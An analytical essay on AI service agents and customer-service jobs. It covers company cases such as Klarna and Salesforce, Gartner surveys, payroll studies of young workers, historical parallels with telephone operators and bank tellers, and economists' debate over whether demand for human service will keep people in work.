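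It isn't clear how much quality had fallen. Klarna said that satisfaction had not dropped after the launch. Kate Leggett of the research company Forrester told the trade publication CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle more complicated questions. Both accounts may be right, because an assistant that settles many simple requests quickly can keep average satisfaction high while failing people with unusual problems. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant in 2024, found that it recited the company's documents accurately and soon passed him to a person.

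In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna's spending on customer service and operations still rose, from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million a year later. That increase is consistent with the claimed savings, because the number of active customers grew by 32% and the cost per active customer fell by about 10%, from 49 cents to 44. But the assistant was already running in 2024, so the comparison can't show what service would have cost without it. The assistant's claimed workload had risen by only 22% since its launch, which suggests that it wasn't taking over a growing share of requests.

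Computer Weekly reports that Klarna's total workforce fell from about 5,500 to below 3,000 between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025, while quarterly revenue more than doubled. It attributes the fall to employees leaving voluntarily and AI taking on their work, but CX Dive reports that Klarna also laid off customer service staff. The totals include all employees, such as engineers and marketers, so they are weak evidence about service jobs.

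Klarna has continued to expand its use of AI, so its 2025 admission was not a retreat from the technology. In November 2026, its *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a personal assistant for WhatsApp and iMessage and opened a waiting list for it. The assistant is meant to shop for customers and handle chores such as returns. The announcement provides no evidence on whether the company now needs fewer service workers.

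### Other companies that cut or came back

The car rental company Hertz sends half of its phone interactions through AI voice agents and has cut its cost per call by more than half, according to Fortune's *Almost 80% of Americans Prefer Human Agents, but Why Is AI Growing* (2026). If both figures cover all calls and staff still take the other half at the old cost, even free AI calls would cut the average cost by only half. The saving may apply only to calls that the AI handles, or the AI may also shorten the calls that staff take, for example by identifying the customer first.

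Fortune also reports that about 80% of consumers still want a person, and that 40% would pay extra to avoid a bot. A customer whose rental car has just broken down can't easily act on either preference. She can choose another company next time, but Hertz's cost per call would not include that lost business.

Salesforce reported a much larger cut. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in August 2025 that it had reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000 because of AI agents, CX Dive reports. Salesforce sells such agents, so it had a strong interest in crediting them, but a 44% cut is too large to dismiss as advertising.

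McDonald's tested an AI system for taking drive-through orders for three years, then dropped it. The system made mistakes such as adding bacon to ice cream and entering an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets. A wrong order wastes food and delays everyone behind the customer, so even a low error rate can be expensive. The trial began in 2021, before today's voice models, so its failure is a poor guide to how a 2026 system would perform.

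Starbucks made a similar misjudgement with ordinary machinery. In April 2025 its chief executive, Brian Niccol, told investors that the company had been removing staff from its cafés in the hope that equipment would make up for them. He said this had proved wrong and that Starbucks would add baristas to more of its cafés. Its customers can usually buy coffee elsewhere nearby, so it quickly loses sales when service is slow or careless.

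These cases are a biased sample. Companies publicise their savings when they want to impress investors, and journalists like stories about firms that boasted and then had to back down. The sample therefore probably misses companies that quietly automated a small share of their work, such as a tenth of their calls.

### What service leaders report

Gartner's surveys of customer service leaders cover more typical firms. Of the 321 leaders surveyed in October 2025, 20% reported reducing the number of agents because of AI, while 55% reported stable staffing and more customers handled (Gartner, 2025).

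In April, Gartner (2026) reported that 31% of 321 leaders surveyed in September and October 2025 had made frontline layoffs in response to AI or planned to by the end of March 2027. This was apparently the same survey in which 20% said they had already cut staff, so the higher figure doesn't mean that layoffs had spread since the autumn. It is higher partly because it includes plans. Gartner also reported that 63% were reducing headcount gradually by not replacing people who left. That is hard to reconcile with the 20%, unless many of the 63% had only just begun or were also describing plans. In addition, 85% were giving agents new duties.

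Gartner's next survey, of 275 leaders in July and August 2026, found little change. Gibson (2026), in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*, reports that 21% had cut human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over the previous 18 months. If the firms that cut were of typical size, that amounts to about 3.5% of all agents at the surveyed firms. Because the survey counts organisations rather than workers, one very large employer could change this figure considerably.

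The share of firms cutting staff hardly rose even though AI agents improved greatly over the same period. One reason may be that firms can reduce staff without dismissing anyone. In the 2026 survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze, and only 20% reported forced reductions. In a call centre with 30% annual turnover, a complete freeze would shrink a team of 100 to about 70 within a year. Leaders may also be reluctant to describe their own departments as replaceable.

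Some firms have cut staff too early. In the same survey, 7% had rehired people after earlier reductions and 11% planned to within 18 months. If all those earlier reductions were due to AI, about a third of the firms that cut have already rehired. In February, Gartner (2026) had predicted that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. Gartner's Kathy Ross attributes the pattern to firms cutting staff based on what they expected AI to do, before it had done it.

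Budgets may encourage firms to replace staff. Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 leaders in April and May and found that their spending on AI had risen by 38%, but their overall budgets by only 2%. Many were moving money from labour to technology. If AI took up a tenth of a department's budget before the increase, spending on everything else would have to fall by 2% to pay for it. A department might therefore cut workers to fund the AI, whether or not the AI can do their work.

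In the summer 2026 survey, only 4% of leaders said AI had brought the return they expected. Some of the other 96% may still have saved money, since a project that cuts costs by 10% falls short if the board was promised 30%. Ivanova describes an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which 64% said the fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits.

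### Helping staff instead of replacing them

A firm can also give its workers an AI assistant that never talks to customers. Alibaba tested both approaches on Taobao in 2024. The AI service agent it tested in August shortened chats by about 17% but lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The assistant it tested at the start of the year had much smaller effects, but customers liked the service slightly better.

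Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, analysed that earlier experiment, which ran for four weeks from 23 January 2024. Alibaba randomly gave the assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 workers, all with less than a year in the job. The assistant, built on the company's Qwen language models, suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. The worker could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

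| Outcome | Effect of having the assistant |
|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% |
| Length of the whole chat | −1.1% |
| Customer rating, out of five | +0.04 |
| Customers back with the same problem within three days | no clear change |

Workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. The estimated effect of using them is roughly four times as large, but that still shortens a chat by only 4%. Identifying the problem took about 36 seconds of a nearly eight-minute chat, so even a big improvement there saves little time. Workers also gained no new powers to issue refunds or replacements, which probably explains why just as many customers came back, whereas Nubank's much larger gains came from an agent that could take actions.

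If costs fall in line with the length of the chat, an assistant like Alibaba's would save 7 cents on a $6 contact. Assistants can save more where problems are longer and more technical. The pre-ChatGPT assistant that made support agents 14% more productive would lower the cost of a contact to $5.26. If the assistant itself cost 10 cents per contact, the firm would save 64 cents, far less than the $2.38 from replacing staff. But a customer who still deals with a person has less reason to leave. If a customer is worth $300 to the firm, assisting staff is the better choice once replacing them drives away an extra 0.6% of customers per contact. For a customer worth $3,000, that threshold falls to 0.06%, so firms are likely to keep people for their most valuable clients.

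The benefit depends on which workers get the assistant. Among the fifth of Taobao workers with the lowest previous ratings, it raised customer ratings by an estimated 0.81 points and shortened chats by 5.7%. Among the highest-rated fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points, and slightly more customers came back. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted the best workers' routines. Those who used the assistant seemed to spend more time in other chats while a customer waited, though the evidence for this is weak.

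These estimates probably exaggerate the differences. The researchers ranked workers by their ratings in the four weeks before the trial, and people who have had an unlucky month tend to do better in the next one with or without AI. The average rating of the lowest group with the assistant rose from 2.18 to 2.98, a gain of 0.80 points. The paper's estimate of the assistant's effect is slightly larger than that, so it doesn't allow for any natural recovery. Still, earlier research also found that beginners and weaker workers gained most, so it makes sense for a firm to start with them and let its best workers decide whether to use the tool.

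A firm can combine the two approaches by having AI handle the first contact and giving an AI assistant to the staff who handle escalations. If the assistant made those workers 14% more productive, an escalated contact would cost $6.58 instead of $7.50. The saving per contact would then rise from $2.38 to about $2.70, not counting the price of the assistant.

AI that assists workers can also lead to job cuts. If each worker handles 14% more requests and demand stays the same, a call centre with 100 workers needs only 88. That cut of about 12% is not far below the average cut of 16.7% at firms that told Gartner they had reduced staff because of AI.

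## Employment in service occupations so far

Finding out whether a service occupation is shrinking takes data from many employers, because when one company cuts staff, as Klarna and Salesforce did, another may be hiring.

### Official counts and projections

The United States had about 2.7 million customer service representatives in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. The bureau expects about 142,000 fewer by 2035, because self-service systems and apps will take over more of their simple tasks, especially in retail. The table adds figures from the bureau's *Fastest declining occupations* and, for counsellors, from the older 2024–34 projections in its *Substance Abuse, Behavioral Disorder, and Mental Health Counselors*.

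| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected for 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | 2,524,100 | −5% |
| Telemarketers | 60,900 | 47,800 | −21% |
| Switchboard operators | 35,400 | 26,200 | −26% |
| Counsellors (2024 and 2034) | 483,500 | 564,600 | +17% |
| All occupations | 170.3 million | 176.2 million | +3.5% |

Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates rank telemarketers, customer service representatives and mental health counsellors in the same order, from highest risk of automation to lowest. The agency expects counselling jobs to grow because more people have mental health and behavioural disorders and more courts require offenders to get counselling, so the growth is not evidence that clients insist on a human.

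These projections are a poor guide to how rapid progress in AI would affect employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assume that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warn that the method is unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster. They also assume full employment in 2035, so they can show which occupations will grow or shrink, but cannot show AI causing mass unemployment.

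Gartner's latest survey suggests a faster decline. Its figures imply that AI-related cuts removed about 3.5% of service agents at the surveyed firms in 18 months. At that pace, about 21% of the jobs would disappear in ten years, four times the official projection. The comparison is rough because the survey doesn't account for hiring at other firms, and some of the agents may work outside the United States.

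Hiring freezes alone could shrink the occupation this fast. The Bureau expects 289,500 openings for customer service representatives each year, all of them to replace people who retire or move to other occupations. That is nearly 11% of the jobs, so AI may reduce hiring long before it leads to dismissals.

### Comparing workers by age

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such effects in records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly help with or do, then tracked employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

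They also split each group by age. If demand for an occupation falls for ordinary reasons, employment would probably fall among older workers too. A decline only among younger workers suggests that something has reduced the need for beginners in particular.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. The paper's headline figure of 19% is the gap between these results. For every 100 young workers at the start in each set of jobs, there were later 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the rest, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of young workers in exposed jobs lost them. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

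The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell, by at least as much as the rate for young workers in the least exposed jobs. This fits Gartner's finding that hiring freezes were more common than forced reductions.

Growth in less exposed jobs made up for about two thirds of the loss, leaving total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds 1.9% lower. The data don't show whether the people who would once have started in a call centre got the other jobs, or whether those jobs are as good.

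### Customer service in the payroll data

Customer service representatives are the second-largest occupation in the most exposed group, which also includes receptionists, telemarketers, debt collectors and travel agents. Mental health counsellors are in the middle group and home health aides in the least exposed one.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the results monthly. In October 2026, its data showed that employment had fallen noticeably since November 2022 among customer service representatives aged 22 to 25 and 26 to 30, but had grown in every older age group. Among home health aides, employment grew most for the youngest workers.

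Customer service is also among the occupations where people using Anthropic's Claude most often hand over tasks completely rather than work through them with it. Across all occupations, employment growth among the youngest workers was 8 to 10 percentage points lower where this measure was one standard deviation higher.

These data therefore do not show displacement across the occupation. But the sample probably makes customer service employment look stronger than it is. It includes only firms that survived the whole period, and their total employment grew by 6.3%, compared with 3.1% for all American payrolls. It also underrepresents retail, which employs more customer service representatives than any other industry and is where the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects automation to reduce demand most.

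Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, more easily than knowledge that comes from experience. A beginner in a call centre mostly looks up standard answers and has not yet learned, as veterans have, which angry customers will calm down if allowed to finish. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, because the link between codified knowledge and slow growth in young people's jobs is no longer significant once the researchers control for the share of workers with a degree.

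### What else changed after 2022

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make firms more cautious about hiring, which hurts people looking for their first job more than people who already have one. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations falling after rates began rising but before ChatGPT came out.

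Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by controlling for how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to earlier changes in interest rates. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations narrowed only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. However, their measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate the drop in hiring that higher rates caused in offices and call centres.

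Over-hiring during the pandemic could produce a similar pattern. An online shop that doubled its support team in 2020 and later let it shrink would look much like one that had installed an AI service agent. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. Reversing the earlier rise accounts for about 13 points of that fall, leaving about 17 unexplained.

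The timing also suggests that AI was not the only cause. With the researchers' broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford lab attributes the earlier declines mostly to other factors. This fits what the technology could do, since few firms could have replaced a support agent with a 2022 chatbot, and even in 2024 GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the retail and airline tasks in Sierra's tests.

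Controlling for education narrows the gap the most, from 18 points to 9. Young graduates may have struggled because the pandemic disrupted their studies, or AI may have hit graduate jobs hardest. Neither explanation applies easily to customer service, which usually requires only a high school diploma. Among occupations with few graduates, employment still fell in the most AI-exposed ones, and the gap extended to workers as old as 30, as it does among customer service representatives.

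Offshoring is harder to rule out. If a company moves its entry-level phone jobs from Ohio to Manila, American payrolls include fewer young customer service workers even if AI has replaced no one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that can't be done remotely, such as receptionists and bank tellers, so offshoring can't explain the whole pattern. But phone support is among the easiest jobs to move abroad, so offshoring could still explain much of the decline in customer service.

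### Studies that find little effect

Broader measures show little sign that AI has affected employment. According to SIEPR, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed fifth. In US Census Bureau data, only 5% of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. A large Danish study found that AI had changed how workers spent their time but not their employment, hours or earnings.

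These findings are more compatible with the payroll study than they seem. Unemployment statistics classify people by their last job, so someone who has never been hired doesn't count as an unemployed customer service representative. Young workers are also a small part of the workforce. In the payroll data, the fall in their employment in exposed jobs is only about half a per cent of all employment, which would be easy to miss in national totals.

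SIEPR also reports that firms that adopted AI grew by 10% over the next two years. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because a firm that is already growing can more easily afford new software.

The most serious challenge to the payroll findings comes from the American Community Survey, a large national Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI was 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in the survey, small enough to be due to chance. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses explain part of the difference. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. The gap for young workers may therefore be real in many offices but much smaller across the economy.

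AI has probably reduced the hiring of young customer service workers since about 2024, but nobody can yet say by how much. There is little sign so far that it has pushed out large numbers of experienced workers.

### Call centres abroad

American employment statistics don't count workers in other countries who serve American customers. If a US bank has 1,000 agents in Ohio and 2,000 in Manila, and AI replaces 600 of the agents in Manila, the bank loses a fifth of its service jobs but American employment figures don't change.

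The Philippine outsourcing industry was still growing when AI service agents began to spread. Its trade association, IBPAP, counted about 1.7 million workers in 2023 and 1.82 million in 2024, and annual revenue rose from about $35.5 billion to $38 billion. Revenue per worker stayed at about $21,000. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, one would expect revenue to grow faster than employment.

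Hiring also continued into 2025. In Jabarian and Henkel's interview experiment, applicants in the two randomised groups alone received about 5,100 job offers over a few months. But all this evidence predates the much better voice agents of 2026, so it can't show whether the growth has lasted.

India's totals are even less informative about call centres. The trade association Nasscom put employment in the technology industry at about 5.8 million in the year to March 2025, and revenue at about $283 billion. Most of that is software and IT services, so call centres could lose many workers without the total falling, as long as software firms kept hiring.

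Low wages protect these jobs only while AI is fairly expensive. In the earlier cost example, replacing an offshore worker who costs $2 per contact saves 13 cents if the AI costs $1. If the AI's cost falls to 20 cents, the saving rises to 93 cents, nearly half of what the worker costs. Offshore jobs could therefore seem safe for years and then become worth automating quite suddenly.

The client company can let its contract with the outsourcing firm expire or renew it for fewer agents. The job losses then happen at the outsourcing firm, in a different country, and the client may not have to dismiss anyone.

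### Telephone operators

Almon Strowger patented an automatic telephone switch in 1891. The Bell System, which ran most American telephone lines, didn't convert its last manual exchange until 1978. The switch could do the operators' main task long before it replaced them, because Bell had to install expensive equipment in one exchange after another. Customers also had to get new telephones and learn to dial, which meant doing part of the operators' work themselves.

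In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied what happened to telephone operators as AT&T automated more than half of the American telephone network between 1920 and 1940. Cities switched to dialling at different times, so the researchers could compare cities that had already switched with cities that hadn't.

Automation eliminated most telephone operator jobs in the cities that adopted it. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards were as likely to find work as before, because clerical and service jobs grew. Ten years later, however, the existing operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working.

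Recent payroll data show that experienced customer service workers have mostly kept their jobs so far, while young people have had trouble getting hired. Telephone operators fared differently, perhaps because of how the technology arrived. When an exchange switched to dialling, most of its operators became unnecessary at once. An AI service agent can take over a few kinds of request at a time, so a firm can often shrink its staff by hiring fewer people. If a future system could suddenly handle most calls, existing workers would be at much greater risk, and the operators' history suggests that many would end up in worse jobs even if total employment did not fall.

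The slow pace of the earlier change is the part of the comparison least likely to apply to AI. A company can send its calls to an AI service agent without rebuilding a telephone exchange, and its customers can use the agent just by talking. Old company databases that are hard to connect to the agent could still slow adoption, as could customers who are reluctant because they remember bad chatbots. But these obstacles are more likely to take years than most of a century to overcome.

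### Bank tellers

People often cite bank tellers as proof that automation need not destroy jobs. *Toil and Technology* (2015), by the economist James Bessen, reports that cash machines reduced the number of tellers a typical urban branch needed from about 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more urban branches. The remaining tellers spent more of their time selling services and building relationships with customers.

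On these figures, the new branches nearly made up for the smaller teams. A bank with 100 branches would have gone from 2,000 tellers to about 1,860, but would have needed only 1,300 without the new branches. Cash machines were only part of the reason for the new branches, because American states were also relaxing their limits on opening them.

The recovery ended around 2010, and teller employment has fallen sharply since. Cash machines had taken over one of the tellers' tasks, but once customers could check their balances and pay bills on their phones, they had much less reason to see a teller at all. They visited branches less often, and banks closed many branches. Call centre employment could fall in the same way if personal AI agents start dealing directly with companies' systems.

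Cheaper service could also increase demand for customer service, since people may ask more questions when they get an answer immediately. But demand would have to grow much more than it did for bank branches. Banks needed about 54% more branches to keep all their tellers. If an AI service agent settles 40% of requests and staff spend as long as before on each of the rest, requests would have to rise by 67% to keep everyone employed. If it settles 80%, customers would have to make five times as many requests.

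## Whether demand for human service can keep people in work

New branches saved bank tellers' jobs for a while because each branch still had work that only people could do. If AI could do all the work of a service job, extra demand would no longer save the job, because the firm could meet that demand with more AI. People would then keep the work only where customers wanted a person to serve them even though AI could do the same work.

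Some economists call this a preference limit to automation. Chess is a common example. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the best programs now play far better than any human, but people still watch humans play because they want to see what a human mind can do. For similar reasons, people may want sympathy from someone who can feel it, or a hand-sewn suit. But people can set such preferences aside. A patient who would rather see a human doctor may choose the machine if it is much more likely to find a tumour.

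### Musicians, waiters and cashiers

Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, argues in its paper *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* that several jobs have survived machines that could have replaced them. The player piano, which plays itself from a roll of punched paper, dates from 1895, and recordings have competed with live music for about as long. Yet hotels and bars still hire pianists, and more than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850.

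One reader replied that the number of musicians has grown only about two and a half times since 1900, while the population has grown more than four and a half times. The population figure is roughly right, since the United States grew from about 76 million people in 1900 to about 340 million now. On these numbers, the country has about 55 percent as many musicians as it would if the occupation had kept pace with the population. The comparison is rough, because the reader took the growth in musicians from Ozimek's chart and definitions of occupations have changed since 1900. Still, Americans are far richer than they were then and can listen to music all day, but most of what they hear is recorded.

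In Ozimek's own account, cinemas employed musicians to accompany silent films until sound films arrived in the late 1920s, and an expensive campaign against "canned music" failed to save those jobs. Bands in bars survived, perhaps because people went to bars partly for the band, whereas cinema audiences went for the film.

Ozimek's second case is waiters. Since 2013, restaurants have been able to put a tablet on each table that lets customers order and pay, and thousands now do. The country still has 1.9 million waiters, slightly below the peak, and official forecasters expect a fall of only 1% over a decade. Ozimek exaggerates when he says the job has been fully automated in theory, because a tablet can't carry plates or clear a table. Better evidence comes from Olive Garden, a restaurant chain where customers can order and pay entirely by tablet, but a waiter still greets them and checks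 on them during the meal. Expensive restaurants, which could easily afford tablets, are less likely to use them and often employ more people per table.

Cashiers are the weakest evidence that demand for human service keeps people in work. Some 3.2 million still have jobs despite self-service checkouts, but these machines mostly shift the scanning to customers, and shops have other reasons to keep staff, such as preventing theft. We also can't tell from the number who remain how many there would have been without the machines. The same is true of the 67,500 travel agents whom Ozimek counts as survivors of online booking.

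Ozimek accepts that lower prices or better quality can outweigh the human touch, as happened with furniture. A few people still buy handmade chairs at craft fairs, but factories make nearly all other chairs. An occupation can therefore survive because some customers prefer people, but employ few workers.

### How cheaper goods could create human jobs

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks demand for people could grow as machines improve. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas uses the term "relational sector" for services such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality, and for goods that are worth more because a person made them.

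Imas argues that if AI makes most goods cheaper to produce, their prices will fall, and people will be able to buy what they bought before and have money left over. They won't spend all of it on more of the same goods, just as people didn't eat ten times as much when food became cheap. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, and most of the money and workers that farming released ended up in services. Imas expects the money saved on cheaper goods to go to the relational sector. If that sector also stays hard to automate, its services will become expensive compared with everything else, which could raise its share of spending further.

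The argument depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1%. If prices stay fixed and the elasticity is *η*, multiplying income by *g* multiplies spending on the service by *g*^*η* and its share of the budget by *g*^(*η* − 1). Suppose people with an income of 100 spend 20 on relational services, and their income then triples to 300.

| Income elasticity | New spending on relational services | New share of spending |
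|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 48 | 16% |
| 1.0 | 60 | 20% |
| 1.3 | 83 | 28% |

People spend more on these services in every row, but the share of income they spend rises only if the elasticity is above one. The effect on jobs depends on carers' pay. If an hour of a carer's time costs the same as before, 48 units buy 2.4 times as many hours as 20 did. If carers' pay triples along with everyone else's income and people still spend 48 units, they get a fifth fewer hours than before. If they spend 83 units, they get about 39% more. In practice, tripling the price would probably also change how much people spend.

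Imas has two reasons for expecting a high elasticity. One is that people want things partly because others can't have them, and this desire is harder to satisfy than hunger. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some other participants, chosen at random, would not be allowed to buy it. But people can also satisfy a desire for exclusivity with things that don't involve contact with a person, such as a beach house.

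The other reason is how rich people spend their money. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much larger for dining out, entertainment and education. But these categories are a crude measure of demand for human service, since entertainment, for example, includes televisions as well as theatre tickets.

Imas claims that spending and employment will shift towards the relational sector, and that this sector will remain a substantial part of the economy. But he thinks workers' share of national income may well shrink.

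### What past shifts can tell us

Imas cites *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2015) to show that rising incomes can move workers between sectors. The paper uses data from 39 countries since the Second World War to separate two reasons why employment moves from farms to factories and then to services. People buy different things as they get richer (the income effect), and they respond to changes in relative prices (the price effect). A 2019 revision estimates that income effects explain over 75% of the shifts.

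A 2020 draft by Comin and colleagues put the estimate slightly lower, at over 73%. The abstract of the final version (2021) attributes "the bulk" of the shifts to income effects but gives no figure. An earlier study of the United States by Timo Boppart found that income and price effects were about equally important. The results differ partly because of assumptions about how strongly people respond to prices as the economy grows.

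How broad the model's categories are matters more for Imas's argument than the exact percentage. The model has only three main sectors, and "services" covers phone contracts and insurance as well as haircuts and nursing. The income elasticity of services is 1.20 for the average American household in the sample and 1.04 for the Netherlands in 2000. In the example above, an elasticity of 1.20 would raise the share from 20% to 25%, while 1.04 would raise it only to 21%. Nobody knows whether the relational part of services has a higher elasticity than the rest.

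This history also doesn't show whether richer people wanted care and education from a human, because for most of the period nobody could buy nursing or teaching without paying a nurse or a teacher. Their spending shows only that they wanted more of both.

### Prints, games and stories

Experiments can separate how much people value a product from how much they care who made it. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints, and told them different things about how much AI had contributed and how many copies existed. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-made one. Imas and Mandel think people regard anything made by AI as easy to reproduce, whatever the seller says about the number of copies.

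These percentages measure what exclusivity adds, not how much more people pay for human work in general. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people valued the human-made print much more than the AI-made one when there was only one copy. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, which Imas attributes to buyers no longer feeling a connection with the artist.

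*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that consumers had no preference for human work in a test of computer games run between July and September 2026. Human participants started with a plain black-and-white game, such as a version of Tetris, and improved it by giving three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8. For the AI-designed games, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a single set of instructions for the same agent and could not test the result. Consumers then stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the improved game instead of the plain one for at least a minute. They paid with real money, and the rules gave them a reason to answer honestly.

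In the first study, consumers offered 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for those designed by people. The AI also beat 180 professionals from creative industries, and consumers rated its games as more creative and more fun. Amateurs had predicted that their own games would fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more.

Telling consumers who had designed a game barely changed the AI's lead, which across the studies was 6.8 cents without the label and 6.0 cents with it. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer had no detectable effect either. The 0.8-cent difference is imprecise, as the reported significance level implies a margin of error of about 6 cents. A human label could therefore be worth almost 7 cents, a large premium on a 37-cent game, but even that would only cancel out the AI's lead.

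Research on fiction suggests that people overestimate how much they care whether a human wrote it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) ran an experiment with real payments in which 654 people were given a story labelled as the work of an AI or a human. Stuff (2025) reports that almost 40% said afterwards they would have paid less for a story by an AI, but the amounts participants chose to pay didn't reflect this. They also spent just as long reading the story when it was labelled as AI.

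In art experiments described by Columbia Business School, people valued human-made work more highly when they saw it alongside work labelled as AI-made, but not when nobody had mentioned AI. If this holds for services, a human waiter or receptionist might become more of a selling point once most competitors use machines.

### Why the results differ

The prints and the games differ in several ways that could explain the results. One is that the human-made print was worth most when only one person could own it, while nobody offered the players an exclusive game. If this difference explains the results, people pay for a scarce piece of someone's attention, and human involvement by itself is worth much less to them.

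People also contributed less to the games. An AI did all the programming, following instructions that averaged 60 words per game from amateur designers and 89 from professionals. The players didn't know the designers. The games also lasted only about a minute, while a print hangs on a wall for years, where its owner can tell visitors about the artist. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to ordinary creative jobs, but are less sure about famous artists or cases where customers know the maker.

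These experiments are indirect evidence about service work because none of them involved a conversation. A nurse who spends ten minutes with one patient resembles the artist with a single print, while a call-centre worker who gives 50 customers a day the same apology is closer to the artist with 500 copies. The label experiments on emotional support are more direct evidence that people value a human source, although customers with an embarrassing problem may prefer a machine.

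### New things to spend money on

Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, accepts that even a mild taste for human service could in theory dominate spending. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he explains why he doubts that it will. One version of his model gives a person's satisfaction as

*u* = *N*(1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

*K* is the quantity of machine-made goods per person, and *L* is the quantity of human service. *N* is the most satisfaction that any quantity of machine-made goods could give a person. Human service stays at *L* = 1 because the number of people doesn't grow with the number of machines. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to what one more unit is worth to the buyer, which is e^(−*K*/*N*) for goods and e^(−1) for human service. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives the shares of spending.

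| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Share spent on human service if *N* stays at 10 | Share if new goods raise *N* as fast as *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 20 | 12% | 5% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

People have the same preference for human service in the middle and last columns. In the middle column, they get more and more of the same goods until another car or coat is worth almost nothing to them, and nearly all their money goes to human service. In the last column, inventors keep coming up with new goods that people want, so spending on machines keeps growing and human service becomes a tiny part of the budget.

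Trammell thinks history looks more like the last column. The descendants of Mongolians living in the year 1000 bought cars and smartphones, whereas an economist of that time might have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of the American economy, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6%. Similarly, Americans drink far more soda than they did in 1940, but the original Coke's share of sales has fallen from over 50% to under 20% because companies kept inventing other drinks.

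Customers' limited time could also reduce demand for human service. A dinner with a human waiter or a session with a human therapist takes an hour the customer could spend on something else. If machines offer much better ways to spend that hour, she may turn down the human version even when it is free. Trammell gives the example of a rich passenger who prefers driverless cars and won't take a taxi with a driver just because it is free.

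Imas has replied that performers are the wrong group to look at. Education, care, hospitality and the other services he has in mind employ nearly 50 million Americans. He also thinks machine-made shirts and chairs displaced craftsmen when most households were too poor to pay for anything better, so demand for human work could recover once basic goods are cheap enough. He notes that today's billionaires spend a good deal on handmade clothes, art and personal service.

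In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell replied that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet they still spend almost nothing on performers. What today's billionaires buy may therefore be a poor guide to what ordinary people will buy when they are equally rich, because by then there will be other things to buy. Imas accepts that if machine-made goods become varied enough fast enough, workers' share of income could fall to zero even with plenty of human service.

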